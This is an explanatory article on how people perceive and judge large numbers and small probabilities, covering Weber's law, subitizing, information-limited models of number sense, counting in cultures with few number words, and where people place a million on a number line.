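# How people judge very large numbers and very small probabilities

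## Ratios, orders of magnitude and ways of writing a small chance

Numerical judgment is the area of psychology concerned with how people estimate, compare and act on quantities. Early work mostly used things a person can see, hear or lift, such as dots, tones and weights, but people also have to judge quantities they cannot perceive directly, like a budget in the billions or a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident. Experiments on number go back at least to 1871, when the English economist William Stanley Jevons threw beans at a tray and guessed how many had landed in it. In many studies since then, people's responses have grown much less than the quantity itself, and sometimes hardly at all. Researchers disagree about why, variously attributing this to the senses, the way people read written numbers, what people care about or the wording of the question. Following this disagreement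 requires a few tools, mostly arithmetic.

### Weber's law

People find it about as hard to tell 10 objects from 12 at a glance as to tell 100 from 120, because the larger collection is 20% bigger in both cases. Under Weber's law, how easily people tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. The law also covers length, weight and pitch. In an example from *Enumeration of small collections violates Weber's law* (Choo and Franconeri, 2013), a viewer who can tell a 2 cm line from a 2.2 cm line three times out of four needs a 22 cm line to do as well with a 20 cm line.

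Ernst Heinrich Weber, a German physiologist, reported the finding in 1834. His former student Gustav Fechner named it and put it into a formula in 1860:

ΔS = kS

Here S is the size of the thing judged, ΔS is the smallest change a person can notice, and k is a constant, the Weber fraction. If k is 0.2, the smallest noticeable change is 2 objects for a group of 10, 20 for a group of 100, and 200 for a group of 1,000. The value of k varies between people and between senses.

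Psychologists call the ability to estimate or compare collections without counting the approximate number sense, and many of them treat Weber's law as its signature. If the law held exactly, the scatter of a person's guesses would be a fixed share of the true number, so someone whose guesses at 20 dots scattered by 3 would scatter by 12 at 80 dots. In *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, Testolin and McClelland (2020) reanalyzed data that other researchers had taken as textbook support for the law and found that the scatter grew more slowly than that. They also fitted curves to data from an older experiment in which people compared displays of dots scattered inside a rectangle of fixed size. One good fit was a scatter of 0.22 × n^0.85, where n is the number of dots, which is about 16% of the number for 10 dots and 11% for 80. Larger collections were therefore somewhat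 easier to compare than the law implies, and "10 against 12 is as hard as 100 against 120" is only a good approximation. The law also fails for sets of up to about four objects, which people name almost without error (psychologists call this subitizing).

Algom (2021), in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, would reserve "Weber's law" for the rule about the smallest noticeable change. He calls the broader idea, that ratios determine how different two things seem, the "Weber principle". Most researchers on number use "Weber's law" for both, which does no harm in the cases below. More importantly, Algom points out that every term in ΔS = kS is physical, so the formula doesn't describe how large anything feels. If a person confuses 100 with 120 as readily as 10 with 12, that doesn't show whether 100 feels ten times as large as 10, or three times, or twice.

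### Linear and logarithmic scales

On a linear scale, such as an ordinary ruler, each step adds the same amount, while on a logarithmic scale each step multiplies by the same amount. Suppose a 10 cm line runs from 1 to 1,000,000. If the scale is linear, 1,000 is about a tenth of a millimetre from the left end. If it is logarithmic, 1,000 is exactly in the middle, because 1,000 is 1,000 times 1, and 1,000,000 is 1,000 times 1,000. Equal ratios cover equal distances on a logarithmic scale, so the stretch from 10 to 12 is as long as the stretch from 100 to 120.

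An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The base-10 logarithm of a number is how many orders of magnitude it is above 1, so it is 3 for a thousand, 6 for a million and 9 for a billion. A billion is therefore three orders of magnitude larger than a million, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 is two orders of magnitude larger than a chance of 1 in 10 million.

Counting in powers of ten is convenient, but it makes enormous gaps look small. A logarithmic line shows the same distance between a million and a billion as between a thousand and a million, though the first gap is a thousand times as wide. Oberholzer (2024), in *The Influence of Basic Cognitive Processes on Economic Decision Making*, retells an old legend about the invention of chess that illustrates the same difficulty. A farmer can choose either a million grains of rice or the grains on a chessboard that has one on the first square and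 twice as many on each square as on the one before. Many people who have not seen the problem before choose the million. The twenty-first square alone holds more than a million grains, and the whole board holds about 18 billion billion, some thirteen orders of magnitude more than the other offer.

Fechner went further than Weber and proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so that each doubling adds the same amount of sensation. Textbooks often merge their two laws into a "Weber–Fechner law", but Algom objects that either can be true while the other is false.

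### Four ways to write one in a million

The same small chance can be written as 0.0001%, 1 in 1,000,000, 0.000001 or odds of 999,999 to 1 against. A percentage counts cases out of a hundred, and a decimal gives the share of a single whole. Odds compare the cases in which the event does not happen with those in which it does, so the figure is 999,999 rather than a million. The difference between "1 in" and "to 1" is too small to matter for rare events but large for common ones. A chance of 1 in 2, for example, is odds of 1 to 1.

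| Chance in a year | Percentage | Decimal | Odds against | People affected per year among 340 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 9,999 to 1 | 34,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.00001 | 99,999 to 1 | 3,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 999,999 to 1 | 340 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0000001 | 9,999,999 to 1 | 34 |

The decimal 0.0001 and the percentage 0.0001% in the table are easy to confuse because they have the same digits, but the decimal is a hundred times larger. A reader who misses the percent sign gets 34,000 people instead of 340, and a reader who drops or adds a single zero is wrong by a factor of ten.

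The United States has roughly 340 million residents: the U.S. Census Bureau, in *Slow Growth Impacts Nation's Largest Counties Hardest* (2026), put the population at 340,003,797 in July 2024 and 341,784,857 a year later. If each resident has a one-in-a-million risk of dying from some cause each year, that cause kills about 340 people a year, a little less than one a day. Chance alone would make the yearly count vary, mostly between 300 and 380. Each resident's risk is still tiny, adding up to about 1 in 12,500 over 80 years.

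A one-in-a-million risk should be stated with a time period, because one in a million per year is a much greater risk than one in a million per lifetime. It also matters whether people face the risk separately or together. In a country of 340 million people, if each person separately has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from something each year, it kills an average of 340 people a year. A single event with the same yearly chance of killing everyone has the same average, but in almost every year it kills nobody.

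### The log-log slope

To compare a study of dots with a study of death tolls or donations, it helps to have one number for how strongly people respond to size. The usual choice comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who asked people to put numbers on the strength of what they sensed. Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, held that for brightness, loudness, heaviness, length and duration, equal ratios in the stimulus produce equal ratios in the sensation. The equation that meets this condition is a power function:

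response = a × quantity^b

The constant a only sets the units, while the exponent b determines how the response changes with the quantity. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(response) = log(a) + b × log(quantity). This is a straight line with slope b when responses are plotted against quantities with logarithmic scales on both axes, so b is called the log-log slope. Economists call it an elasticity.

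A hundredfold increase in quantity shows what b means:

- With b = 1, the response also grows a hundredfold, in proportion.
- With b = 0.5, it grows tenfold, since 10 is the square root of 100.
- With b = 0, it does not change at all.

An exponent between 0 and 1 means that people compress the range, and one above 1 means that they stretch it. A table of typical exponents from Appalachian State University lists 1.0 for the length of a line, so a line twice as long looks twice as long. The exponent is 0.33 for the brightness of a patch of light in the dark, so doubling the light makes it look only 1.26 times as bright. It is 1.7 for the effort of squeezing with the hand, so doubling the force makes it feel 3.25 times as strong.

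Two measurements are enough to calculate the slope b. Suppose one group would pay an average of $20 per person to protect 1,000 acres of forest, and another would pay an average of $30 per person to protect 100,000 acres. The payment is 1.5 times as large and the area is 100 times as large, so b = log(1.5) / log(100), or about 0.09, which is close to no response to size.

The following sections use b to compare results. Slopes calculated from two published figures, rather than reported by the researchers, are labelled as calculations because they are weak evidence. A straight line passes through any two points, so two figures cannot show whether the responses follow a power function. Such a slope also has no margin of error unless someone works one out from the original data. If a few people gave huge answers, a slope based on averages can differ a good deal from one based on medians.

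The slope b also does not measure accuracy. People who overestimated every death toll tenfold would have a slope of exactly 1, and people who gave the same answer for every toll would have a slope of 0, even if that answer was right for one of them.

### Perceiving, placing and valuing

Sensing quantity, telling a million from a billion, and caring about the difference are different abilities, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Popular writers on large numbers often reason from each to the next: because the brain senses quantity on a logarithmic scale, people cannot really tell a million from a billion, and so they do not care about the difference.

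People perceive a quantity when they judge it directly, without symbols, as with a crowd or a screen of dots in front of them. Weber's law applies to this kind of judgment.

Weber's law does not describe how people compare written numbers. Algom mentions a study that reported a Weber fraction of 8% for them, and points out that this would make 216 the nearest larger number a person could tell from 200. In fact anyone who can read numbers can tell 200 from 201. People can still badly misjudge how far apart two written numbers are, and the notation may be the cause. Oberholzer gave adults unfamiliar place-value systems, in which a digit's value depends on its position in a way they had never practised, and asked them to mark numbers on a ruler. Their marks fell in a pattern that looked logarithmic. Her explanation is that people misjudge how fast value multiplies from one position to the next.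 She notes that researchers have found a different curve, a power function, with clouds of dots. A curved pattern in a task like this is therefore poor evidence that people sense quantity logarithmically. Oberholzer's explanation may not apply to everyone who misplaces a billion, though, because adults have had decades of practice with ordinary decimal numbers.

Valuing covers what people would pay, how much they worry and what they do. Someone can know that 200,000 is a hundred times 2,000 and still offer the same sum to save either number of birds, which researchers call scope insensitivity. A person with $50 to spare cannot give a hundred times as much for a hundred times the good, and economists have long assumed that each extra dollar is worth less to its owner than the one before. It is therefore debatable whether b should be 1 for valuing, though it plainly should be for an estimate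 of how many people died.

Schley and Peters (2014), in *Assessing “Economic Value”*, examined whether each extra dollar is worth less to people partly because of how they read the figures. In three studies, people's inexact sense of how large the written numbers were appeared to guide how much they valued sums such as $40 and $100, and how they chose between gambles. It also helped explain why people who are good with numbers value money differently from others. If this is right, people's payments can barely rise with the amount because they are indifferent to the larger amount, because they grasp the figure poorly, or both, and a study that records only the payments cannot separate these causes.

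Perception plays little part in how people judge very small chances. Nobody has enough experience of a one-in-a-million yearly risk to judge it by, since a person could live for centuries without meeting it. People rely instead on a written number or the memory of a news report, so how the number is written can matter a great deal.

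## Counting beans at a glance: exact up to four, approximate beyond

The Scottish philosopher Sir William Hamilton thought that anyone who threw a handful of marbles on the floor would have trouble seeing more than six or seven of them at once. Jevons tested this with beans. He set a shallow, round paper box, four and a half inches across and lined with white paper, in the middle of a black tray. Then he threw some black beans toward it without counting them, guessed the number in the box the moment they came to rest, and counted them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Brain Perceives Small Numbers Better* (2023), he did this more than 1,000 times.

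Shawcross (2015), in *Jevons'es Data*, reproduces the results that Jevons published in *Nature* in 1871. Jevons never made a mistake with three or four beans. With five he was wrong in 5% of throws, which surprised him. With six he was right 120 times, guessed five 7 times and guessed seven 20 times. To describe how his mistakes grew, he fitted a formula to the average size of his error:

average error = 0.116 × (n − 4½)

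Here n is the true number of beans. For six beans the formula gives an average error of 0.17, and his actual average was 0.18 (he was off by one bean in 27 of 147 throws). For fifteen beans it gives about 1.2.

Burr, Turi and Anobile (2010), in *Subitizing but not estimation of numerosity requires attentional resources*, credit Jevons with showing that error rises in direct proportion to the number, as Weber's law requires. Jevons's own formula is slightly different, because error starts rising from 4½ instead of zero. By that formula, his error was about 3% of the number at six beans and 8% at fifteen, so it grew even as a percentage of the number.

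The experiment has obvious weaknesses. Jevons was the only subject, he knew what he was looking for, and only his own discipline limited how long he looked. The throws were also spread unevenly, with 156 of seven beans but only 23 of three and 11 of fifteen. Someone who misjudged three beans one time in ten would still have about a 9% chance of judging all 23 throws correctly. Jevons acknowledged that other people's limits might differ from his. Still, the pattern he found has held up well in laboratories with better equipment.

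### Subitizing and its limit

The psychologists E. L. Kaufman, M. W. Lord, T. W. Reese and J. Volkmann coined the name "subitizing" in 1949, from the Latin *subitus*, meaning sudden. They flashed arrays of dots for 200 milliseconds so that people would have no time to count. According to Thomas, Phillips and Young (1999), in *Comparative cognition*, people judged up to about six dots quickly, accurately and with confidence. They were slower, less accurate and less sure with larger arrays, and Kaufman's group called judging these "estimation".

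Most researchers now put the limit at about four, but it depends a good deal on the task. Thomas and colleagues had noticed that squirrel monkeys could learn to tell seven dots from eight, which seemed to put them ahead of Kaufman's human subjects. They suspected that the monkeys had an easier job, since a monkey only had to choose between two arrays while Kaufman's subjects had to name a number. So they gave 140 students a task closer to the monkeys'. Each student knew that every slide would show one of two neighbouring numbers of dots, and pressed a button for the lower or the higher. A mask followed each 200-millisecond flash. This is a cluttered image that stops people from counting the dots in an afterimage. All 20 students who had to tell four from five passed, as did 8 of the 20 who had seven against eight and 2 of the 20 who had ten against eleven.

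However, the passing mark was lenient. A student needed 90% correct in any 20 successive trials out of up to 200, and someone who was right only two times in three would have a fair chance of passing by luck. The few who passed on the hardest pairs may not have been seeing ten and eleven exactly.

When people can look for as long as they like, each additional item up to four adds 40 to 100 milliseconds to their response time, and each one after that adds 250 to 350, according to studies that Burr and colleagues cite. The increase is larger after four because people have started to count. But Burr and colleagues also cite a 1992 analysis by Balakrishnan and Ashby, who found that mental effort rose with every extra item, below four as well as above, without a clear break.

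People who see more than four objects and have no time to count them must rely on the approximate number sense. *Origins of Mathematical Intuitions*, a book chapter, demonstrates this sense with two figures. The reader stares for 30 seconds at a point with 10 dots on its left and 100 on its right, then looks at a second figure with 40 dots on each side. The left side now seems to have clearly more dots than the right. Staring at a large collection makes the next one seem less numerous, much as staring at a bright light makes the next thing look dim. Many readers will also feel that both sides have fewer than 40 dots, because people tend to underestimate large collections without training.

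This rough sense of number does not depend on schooling. *How Humans Count* (Piazza and Izard, 2009) reports that it follows Weber's law in Western and remote cultures, in infants and in various animals. Quanta Magazine adds bees, fish and crows, and describes how lions use it to decide whether to fight a rival group and guppies use it to find the larger shoal.

### One ability or two

The simplest explanation of subitizing is that people judge small numbers with the same approximate number sense they use for large ones. Suppose this sense can tell two quantities apart when they differ by at least about a quarter. It could then distinguish four from five, which differ by a quarter, but not reliably five from six, which differ by a fifth. People would be exact up to four only because small whole numbers are further apart in relative terms.

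Revkin, Piazza and colleagues tested the theory in *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* (2008). If only ratios matter, telling 10, 20, 30 and 40 dots apart should be as easy as telling 1, 2, 3 and 4 apart. Eighteen adults named how many dots they saw in two tasks. One task showed 1 to 8 dots, and the other showed 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80, with answers only in tens. A mask followed the dots, and participants had one second to answer. Because people have far more practice at naming three things than thirty, the researchers showed everyone examples first, told them the right answer after each mistake and excluded the early blocks as training.

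People made almost no errors with one to four dots but often made them with 20 and 30. Across each task's whole range, the error rate was 21% for the small numbers and 51% for the tens. The scatter of the answers, as a share of the average answer, was 5% for the small numbers and 23% for the tens. This scatter jumped between four and five dots but not between 40 and 50.

Revkin and colleagues also measured the sharpness of each person's number sense with a separate task, judging which of two clouds had more dots. People with a sharper number sense were more consistent at naming the number of dots when there were 5 to 7 or 20 to 70, but not when there were 2 to 4. How far a person could subitize did not correlate with the sharpness of the number sense (r = −0.03). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the subitizing limits were all close to 4.4 and, with only 17 people,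 even a moderate true correlation could have gone undetected.

The tens task ruled out Weber's law alone as an explanation of subitizing, but it is less conclusive about whether people have two separate systems. Revkin and colleagues considered whether one system might handle all numbers but be unusually precise with small ones. They argued that this would be hard to tell apart from subitizing under another name.

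Burr and colleagues tried to disrupt one ability without affecting the other. In one experiment, observers watched a rapid stream of twelve letters, eleven white and one yellow, followed by a cloud of one to eight dots for 130 milliseconds and then a mask. They had to report the yellow letter and then the number of dots. For a few hundred milliseconds after people pick out a target like the yellow letter, they are bad at attending to anything else, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink. In the other experiment, observers judged the arrangement of four coloured squares in the centre of the screen while the dots appeared around them.

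With nothing else to attend to, observers were perfect or nearly so with two and three dots. When they also had a demanding second task, the scatter in their estimates for two to four dots rose to between 10% and 15% of the number. This was about the same as for five to seven dots, where the second task made little difference. Burr and colleagues concluded that the rough sense of number works at all sizes, and that for small numbers a second mechanism, which needs attention and can handle about four items, makes the estimate exact. Earlier theorists had assumed that subitizing happens before attention comes into play.

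Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008), in *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, had already found that a second task badly damages judgments of small numbers, and they believed it harms judgments of large numbers equally. Burr and colleagues reexamined those data and saw a much smaller effect on large numbers. They attribute part of the disagreement to counting errors without regard to their size. Mistaking 2 for 3 and mistaking 10 for 11 each count as one error, although the first is off by 50% and the second by 10%. Their argument is reasonable, but their own experiments had only three and four observers, who did thousands of trials between them. Such small samples are normal in vision research and enough to show what those seven people did, but a larger study would be a more convincing test of the claim that estimates of five to seven stay completely unaffected.

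### Neurons in the medial temporal lobe

In 2023, Esther Kutter, Florian Mormann, Andreas Nieder and others in Tübingen and Bonn published recordings from single neurons in people that supported the case for two mechanisms. They worked with 17 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw between one and nine dots and indicated whether the number was odd or even. According to SciTechDaily, the patients made practically no mistakes up to four dots, but above four they were slower and less accurate.

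Some neurons fire most for one particular number, called the neuron's preferred number. The team had 801 recordings of single neurons. A neuron whose preferred number was three fired for three and very little for two or four, while one whose preferred number was eight also fired for seven and nine. According to Quanta Magazine, the neurons for one to four were about equally precise, and above four the precision fell as the number grew. The researchers think an additional process stops neurons for small numbers from firing at the wrong number. Nieder had previously believed there was a single mechanism that became less precise as numbers grew. "I had a hard time believing that there's really this dividing line," he told Scientific American.

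The evidence is less direct than it sounds. The patients' doctors had placed the electrodes where they needed them, in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, whereas most number neurons in monkeys are in the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Pedro Pinheiro-Chagas, a neurologist who commented on the study for Quanta Magazine, suspects that the cells respond to concepts, just as a neuron in an earlier study responded to pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston. A cell for the concept "three" would fire precisely whenever the patient knew there were three dots. If so, the recordings would reflect the patients' accurate answers up to four but not show how they got them.

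Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the finding real validation that small and large numbers look different in the brain, but he warned that a single process can produce two different patterns. Three years earlier, he and Samuel Cheyette had worked out mathematically how this could happen.

### Exactness on a limited budget

Cheyette and Piantadosi asked how a good number sense would behave if it could take in only a limited amount of information at a glance. They derived their results from two facts about the world and the observer, without assuming that small numbers get special treatment.

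People need small numbers far more often than large ones. How often people use the word for a number n, and how often they meet groups of n things, are both roughly proportional to 1/n². A person therefore has to recognise two things about a quarter as often as one thing, and seven things about 1/49 as often.

An observer gets only a limited amount of information from looking, which Cheyette and Piantadosi measure in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An unlikely answer carries more information than a likely one. Before looking, the observer expects small numbers, in line with the inverse-square rule. Becoming certain that there are n dots takes log₂(1/P(n)) bits, where P(n) is the chance of n under that rule. The last column below is calculated from this formula.

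| Number of dots | Frequency compared with one dot | Bits needed to be certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1/25 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 1/36 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 7.4 |

Now suppose the observer can take in a fixed number of bits and wants to make the expected squared error as small as possible. Squaring means that a miss by three counts nine times as much as a miss by one. The quantity to minimise is

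Σ P(n) × Σ Q(k given n) × (n − k)²

in which Q(k given n) is the probability that someone who sees n dots has the impression of k, the inner sum runs over the possible impressions k, and the outer one over the true numbers n.

With a budget of 5.5 bits, five dots cost 5.4, so the observer can afford to be certain about them. Being certain and right means an error of zero, and nothing can beat that. All numbers up to five are therefore exact. Six dots cost more than the budget, so the observer has to leave some probability on other numbers. Since large misses are so expensive, the best plan is to keep the remaining uncertainty close to the true number. Working this out exactly gives

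Q(k given n) ∝ P(k) × exp(−(P(n)/λ) × (n − k)²)

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to" and λ is a constant chosen so that the observer uses up the budget and no more. The exponential part is a bell curve centred on the true number. Its width is proportional to the square root of λ/P(n). Because P(n) falls as 1/n², the square root of 1/P(n) rises in step with n, and the spread of the guesses grows with the number, as in Weber's law. The factor P(k) pulls guesses toward smaller numbers, which explains why people underestimate when they see too little.

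The single calculation therefore yields exact answers up to a threshold and approximate ones above it. Cheyette and Piantadosi compare this with an animal whose gait changes abruptly from walk to trot to gallop as it speeds up, although it uses the same lungs and legs throughout. The calculation matches Weber's law only approximately, because the constant λ has a different value for each n, so the spread is not strictly proportional to the number. Testolin and McClelland's reanalysis found that scatter grows more slowly than the number, which is a problem for both this account and Weber's law.

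To test the theory, Cheyette and Piantadosi ran four online experiments after publishing their predictions and analysis plan. Each had 110 participants, and the researchers dropped the ten with the largest errors, as planned. Participants saw between 1 and 15 dots, then a mask, and typed their estimate of the number. In three of the experiments, the dots stayed up for between 40 and 640 milliseconds, and the researchers held constant the dots' size, density or total area so that people could not use these to judge the number. In the fourth, the dots stayed up for 200 milliseconds and varied from faint to dark.

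The theory predicts that the range of exact answers shrinks when people have less information, and it did. When people saw the dots for 40 milliseconds, they made mistakes even with very few, but at longer exposures they were nearly perfect with small numbers. They also underestimated large collections at short exposures, though on average this had stopped by about 160 milliseconds. Making the dots fainter had much the same effect as showing them more briefly.

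From the answers, Cheyette and Piantadosi estimated that people take in about 49 bits a second up to a ceiling of about 4.2 bits, which they would reach in less than a tenth of a second. By the table above, 4.2 bits is enough for three dots but half a bit short of certainty about four, so a person shown four dots would be right about nine times in ten. The ceiling varied between people, from 2.8 bits, enough for two dots, to 5.7, enough for five and nearly six. Each person's ceiling accounts for both where they stop being exact and how rough their guesses are beyond that point.

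The model also fitted the data far better than two rivals on a standard score that penalises extra parameters. A gap of more than 10 counts as strong evidence, and the gaps here were 3,076 against a plain Weber's law and 768 against a version in which precision improves with time. But both rivals assumed a single rough sense for all numbers, an idea that Revkin and colleagues had already refuted. Cheyette and Piantadosi did not report a comparison with the theory they were arguing against, in which an exact mechanism for small numbers works alongside a rough one.

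### From number to location

The 2020 account did not explain how a person gets a number from a scene. Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi (2024), in *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics*, moved the information limit to an earlier stage. In their model, the observer tries only to remember where objects are in a 7-by-7 grid, and the number comes from adding up beliefs about the grid's cells.

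Scenes with many objects take more information to store in this model because the objects can be arranged in so many ways. Three objects can occupy a 49-cell grid in 18,424 ways, and eight can do so in about 451 million. By the same kind of calculation as before, storing a scene exactly takes about 18 bits for three objects, 22 for four and 26 for five.

In the first experiment, participants saw a grid with some cells filled in, then a mask, then the same grid with one cell changed, and had to click on the changed cell. They didn't need to know how many cells were filled. They did well with a few filled cells and worse as the number grew, especially when the first grid appeared for only 50 milliseconds. Fitting the model to their clicks gave information limits of about 18 bits at 50 milliseconds, 22.5 at 150 and 28 at 450. These are close to the amounts the model requires to represent three,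 four and five objects, so the limit on subitizing also appears in a test of memory for location.

A second group of 100 saw the same grids and typed the number of filled cells. The budgets estimated from their answers were within a tenth of those from the clicks. In a third experiment, 100 people did both tasks, and those who were better at finding the changed cell were also better at judging number (r = 0.63). That correlation is as high as the one between the two halves of the clicking task, one with cells appearing and the other with cells disappearing. It might only show that some participants paid more attention, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the better half of the estimators, and the correlation was still 0.51. They added the third experiment only after a reviewer asked for it, but it is the most persuasive of the three because it tests the same people on both tasks.

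Many supporters of two systems could accept most of this. Cheyette and colleagues write that their claim "is not that there is one rather than two systems." They propose that one system picks out individual objects and a second uses its output to compute a number. But they deny that exactness up to four and roughness above it are properties of the number system.

Some findings are harder to explain with Cheyette and colleagues' account. The best known comes from a 2002 study by Feigenson, Carey and Hauser, in which infants watched an experimenter put crackers in two containers and then crawled to one of them. The infants chose the larger amount when the choice was two crackers against one or three against two, but not when it was four against two or six against three. A rough sense based on ratios should make four against two easier than three against two. The infants' behaviour makes more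 sense if they were tracking each cracker individually and lost track above three. Cheyette and colleagues answer that infants may have a very small budget, that their model's predictions fell within the margin of error of the published data, and that other studies of infants found no such failure.

Burr's attention experiments raise a similar difficulty. If one budget governs everything, a distracting task that uses part of it should also make estimates of six or seven worse, but Burr and colleagues saw hardly any change. Cheyette and colleagues argue, in a different context, that changing the budget moves the subitizing limit much more than it changes the precision of large estimates. This might resolve the difficulty, though nobody has shown that it accounts for Burr's numbers.

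On balance, Cheyette and Piantadosi have shown that the abrupt change at four is poor evidence for two systems, since one system with limited capacity would show it too. Better evidence would be damage to exact perception of small numbers that leaves estimation of larger ones intact, or the reverse, but the most direct attempt to find this so far tested seven people. Whether there are one or two systems matters less for judgments about very large numbers, because on every theory people perceive more than about six objects only roughly unless they count or use another trick.

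### Seeing groups

One such trick is to look at groups. Hamilton had already noticed that people can take in as many groups of two, three or five marbles as single marbles. Twelve dots scattered at random are beyond anyone's subitizing range, but if they are arranged as three clusters of four, people can see both small numbers at once and multiply them.

Gillian Starkey and Bruce McCandliss found in 2014 that schoolchildren could report the number of dots faster when the dots came in small groups, an effect they named "groupitizing". The advantage grew over the first years of school and was correlated with arithmetic skill, as one would expect if children have to add or multiply the groups. Giovanni Anobile, Burr and others reported in 2020 that adults' quick estimates also became more precise when the dots formed clusters small enough to subitize. In the same year, Lorenzo Ciccione and Stanislas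 Dehaene found that counting improves when the groups all have the same number of items in the same pattern. The six on a die is a familiar example, with its two rows of three.

Groupitizing may also have affected the experiments on subitizing. Revkin's participants were somewhat better with five to eight dots than with the tens, which should not happen if they used only the rough sense for both. Revkin and colleagues suggest that people saw a few dots exactly and estimated the rest, a method that does not work with 50. The model of Cheyette and colleagues cannot yet handle such effects because it cannot represent a cluster as one thing.

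Grouping lets people see exactly how many objects there are, up to perhaps a dozen or two, but they can take in only about four groups at a glance, the same limit as for single objects. Beyond that people need to count, and they need something to keep their place as they do.

### Counting without number words

Most people use words to keep their place when counting, so psychologists have studied speakers of languages with few number words. The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported giving matching tasks to a few Pirahã adults. For example, he laid out a row of batteries and asked them to put down the same number. They also had to match a row turned sideways, copy a group seen only briefly, and say whether any nuts were left in a can after Gordon had dropped several in and taken some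 out one by one. They were accurate up to two or three objects. With more they made mistakes, but their answers stayed near the right number and became more scattered as it grew, much as Jevons's had.

Gordon took this to mean that people without number words cannot grasp exact large quantities, but a 2008 study by Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and others makes that conclusion look too strong. The Pirahã participants matched rows of objects almost perfectly when they could pair the objects one by one, but made mistakes when they had to remember a quantity or match it in a different arrangement. The word earlier researchers had translated as "one" could also refer to as many as six things when a speaker saw a collection shrink from ten. The Pirahã therefore seem to understand when two sets match, but they lack a way to hold an exact number in memory after the set is gone.

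The Mundurucu, also in Brazil, have number words up to about five, but they use most of them loosely. Pierre Pica, Dehaene and others reported in 2004 that speakers also used the expression for five, which means something like "a handful", for six to nine dots. The Mundurucu did nearly as well as French adults at judging which of two clouds of 20 to 80 dots had more, but much worse at exact subtraction. In the subtraction task, participants watched some dots go into a can and some come out, then said or pointed to how many remained. The answer was never more than two, yet the Mundurucu often got it wrong when the can had started with more than three or four dots, while the French rarely did. In *Log or Linear?* (2008), Dehaene, Izard and colleagues studied where the Mundurucu place numbers on a line.

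Both groups have a normal rough sense of number and can judge the first few numbers exactly, but beyond those they do so unreliably or not at all. It is harder to establish whether the lack of number words causes this. People who have little use for exact numbers may neither coin words for them nor practise the skills the tests require, and some of the tasks must have seemed very odd to the participants. The Pirahã matching results do suggest that number words mainly help people remember exact quantities.

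### How long it takes to count to a billion

With number words, a person can in principle count exactly to any number, given enough time. At one number per second without stopping, counting to a thousand takes just under 17 minutes, to a million 11.6 days, and to a billion 31.7 years.

Those figures are too low for anyone who says the numbers aloud. Most numbers below a million have six digits, and "seven hundred seventy-seven thousand, seven hundred seventy-seven" has twenty syllables, which take about four seconds at a normal speaking pace. The figures also leave out breaks. Even at one number a second, someone who counted for eight hours a day would need 35 days to reach a million and 95 years to reach a billion.

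Counting objects silently is faster. Burr and colleagues cite a range of times per item for counting more than four objects, and 300 milliseconds is in the middle of it. At that rate, a person who never stopped or lost count would need three and a half days to count a million dots and nine and a half years to count a billion.

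## Placing one million on a line from a thousand to a billion

Hardly anyone has counted a million things, let alone a billion, so people know such numbers mainly as words and digits. Psychologists test how well people understand them with a number-line task, in which a person marks where a number belongs on a line whose two ends are labelled. Suppose the left end is a thousand and the right end is a billion. The distance from the left end to one million, as a share of the whole line, is

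(1,000,000 − 1,000) / (1,000,000,000 − 1,000) ≈ 0.001

so one million belongs about 0.1% of the way along. On a line 20 cm long, that is a fifth of a millimetre from the left end, and an ordinary pencil mark there would cover both numbers. The number that belongs in the middle is about 500 million.

Many people put one million near the middle instead, and they could do so for either of two reasons. Someone with a logarithmic sense of number would do it because a million is a thousand times a thousand, and a billion is a thousand times a million. Someone else might treat "thousand, million, billion" as a list with equal steps, like "one, two, three", and space the other numbers evenly between neighbouring words. The table shows where each of them would put six numbers, as a percentage of the distance from left to right.

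| Number | Correct position | Evenly spaced number words | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 33% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 1% | 50.5% | 67% |
| 100 million | 10% | 55% | 83% |
| 500 million | 50% | 75% | 95% |

The last two columns match at one million but almost nowhere else. On a logarithmic scale, 10 million is a sixth of the line beyond one million because it is ten times as large. If the words are evenly spaced, it is almost on top of one million, since both are small next to 500 million. A person who spaces the words evenly places numbers correctly within each half, but between landmarks that are in the wrong places. A study that asked only about one million could not tell whether a person was using a logarithmic scale or spacing the words evenly.

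### Evenly spaced words

Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to place numbers on a line from a thousand to a billion. About half placed them linearly. Nearly all the others put one million about halfway along the line and spaced the numbers evenly within each half, as in the third column of the table. Earlier theories had predicted that people would place the numbers either linearly or along a smooth compressed curve.

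In a 2017 Nautilus article, the science writer Elizabeth Landau puts this second group at about 35% of participants, which would leave roughly one person in seven who did neither. She notes that the samples in the two experiments were not very large, so the shares are rough. According to her article, people usually did well when both numbers had the same label, as with 2 million and 800 million, but many saw almost no difference between 980 million and 2 billion. Spacing the number words evenly would produce this mistake, because 980 million is just before the billion mark and 2 billion is just after it.

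Writing the numbers in digits did not help. The number words could still be causing the error, because people probably read 1,000,000 as "one million" and the commas divide the digits at the same places as the words do.

Children rarely hear words like "million." In *A million is more than a thousand*, Cheung and Ansari (2022) asked 125 children aged five to eight which of two number words was larger. They treat learning the order of these words as a first step toward understanding them. The adults who put one million in the middle of the line knew the order but misjudged the distances.

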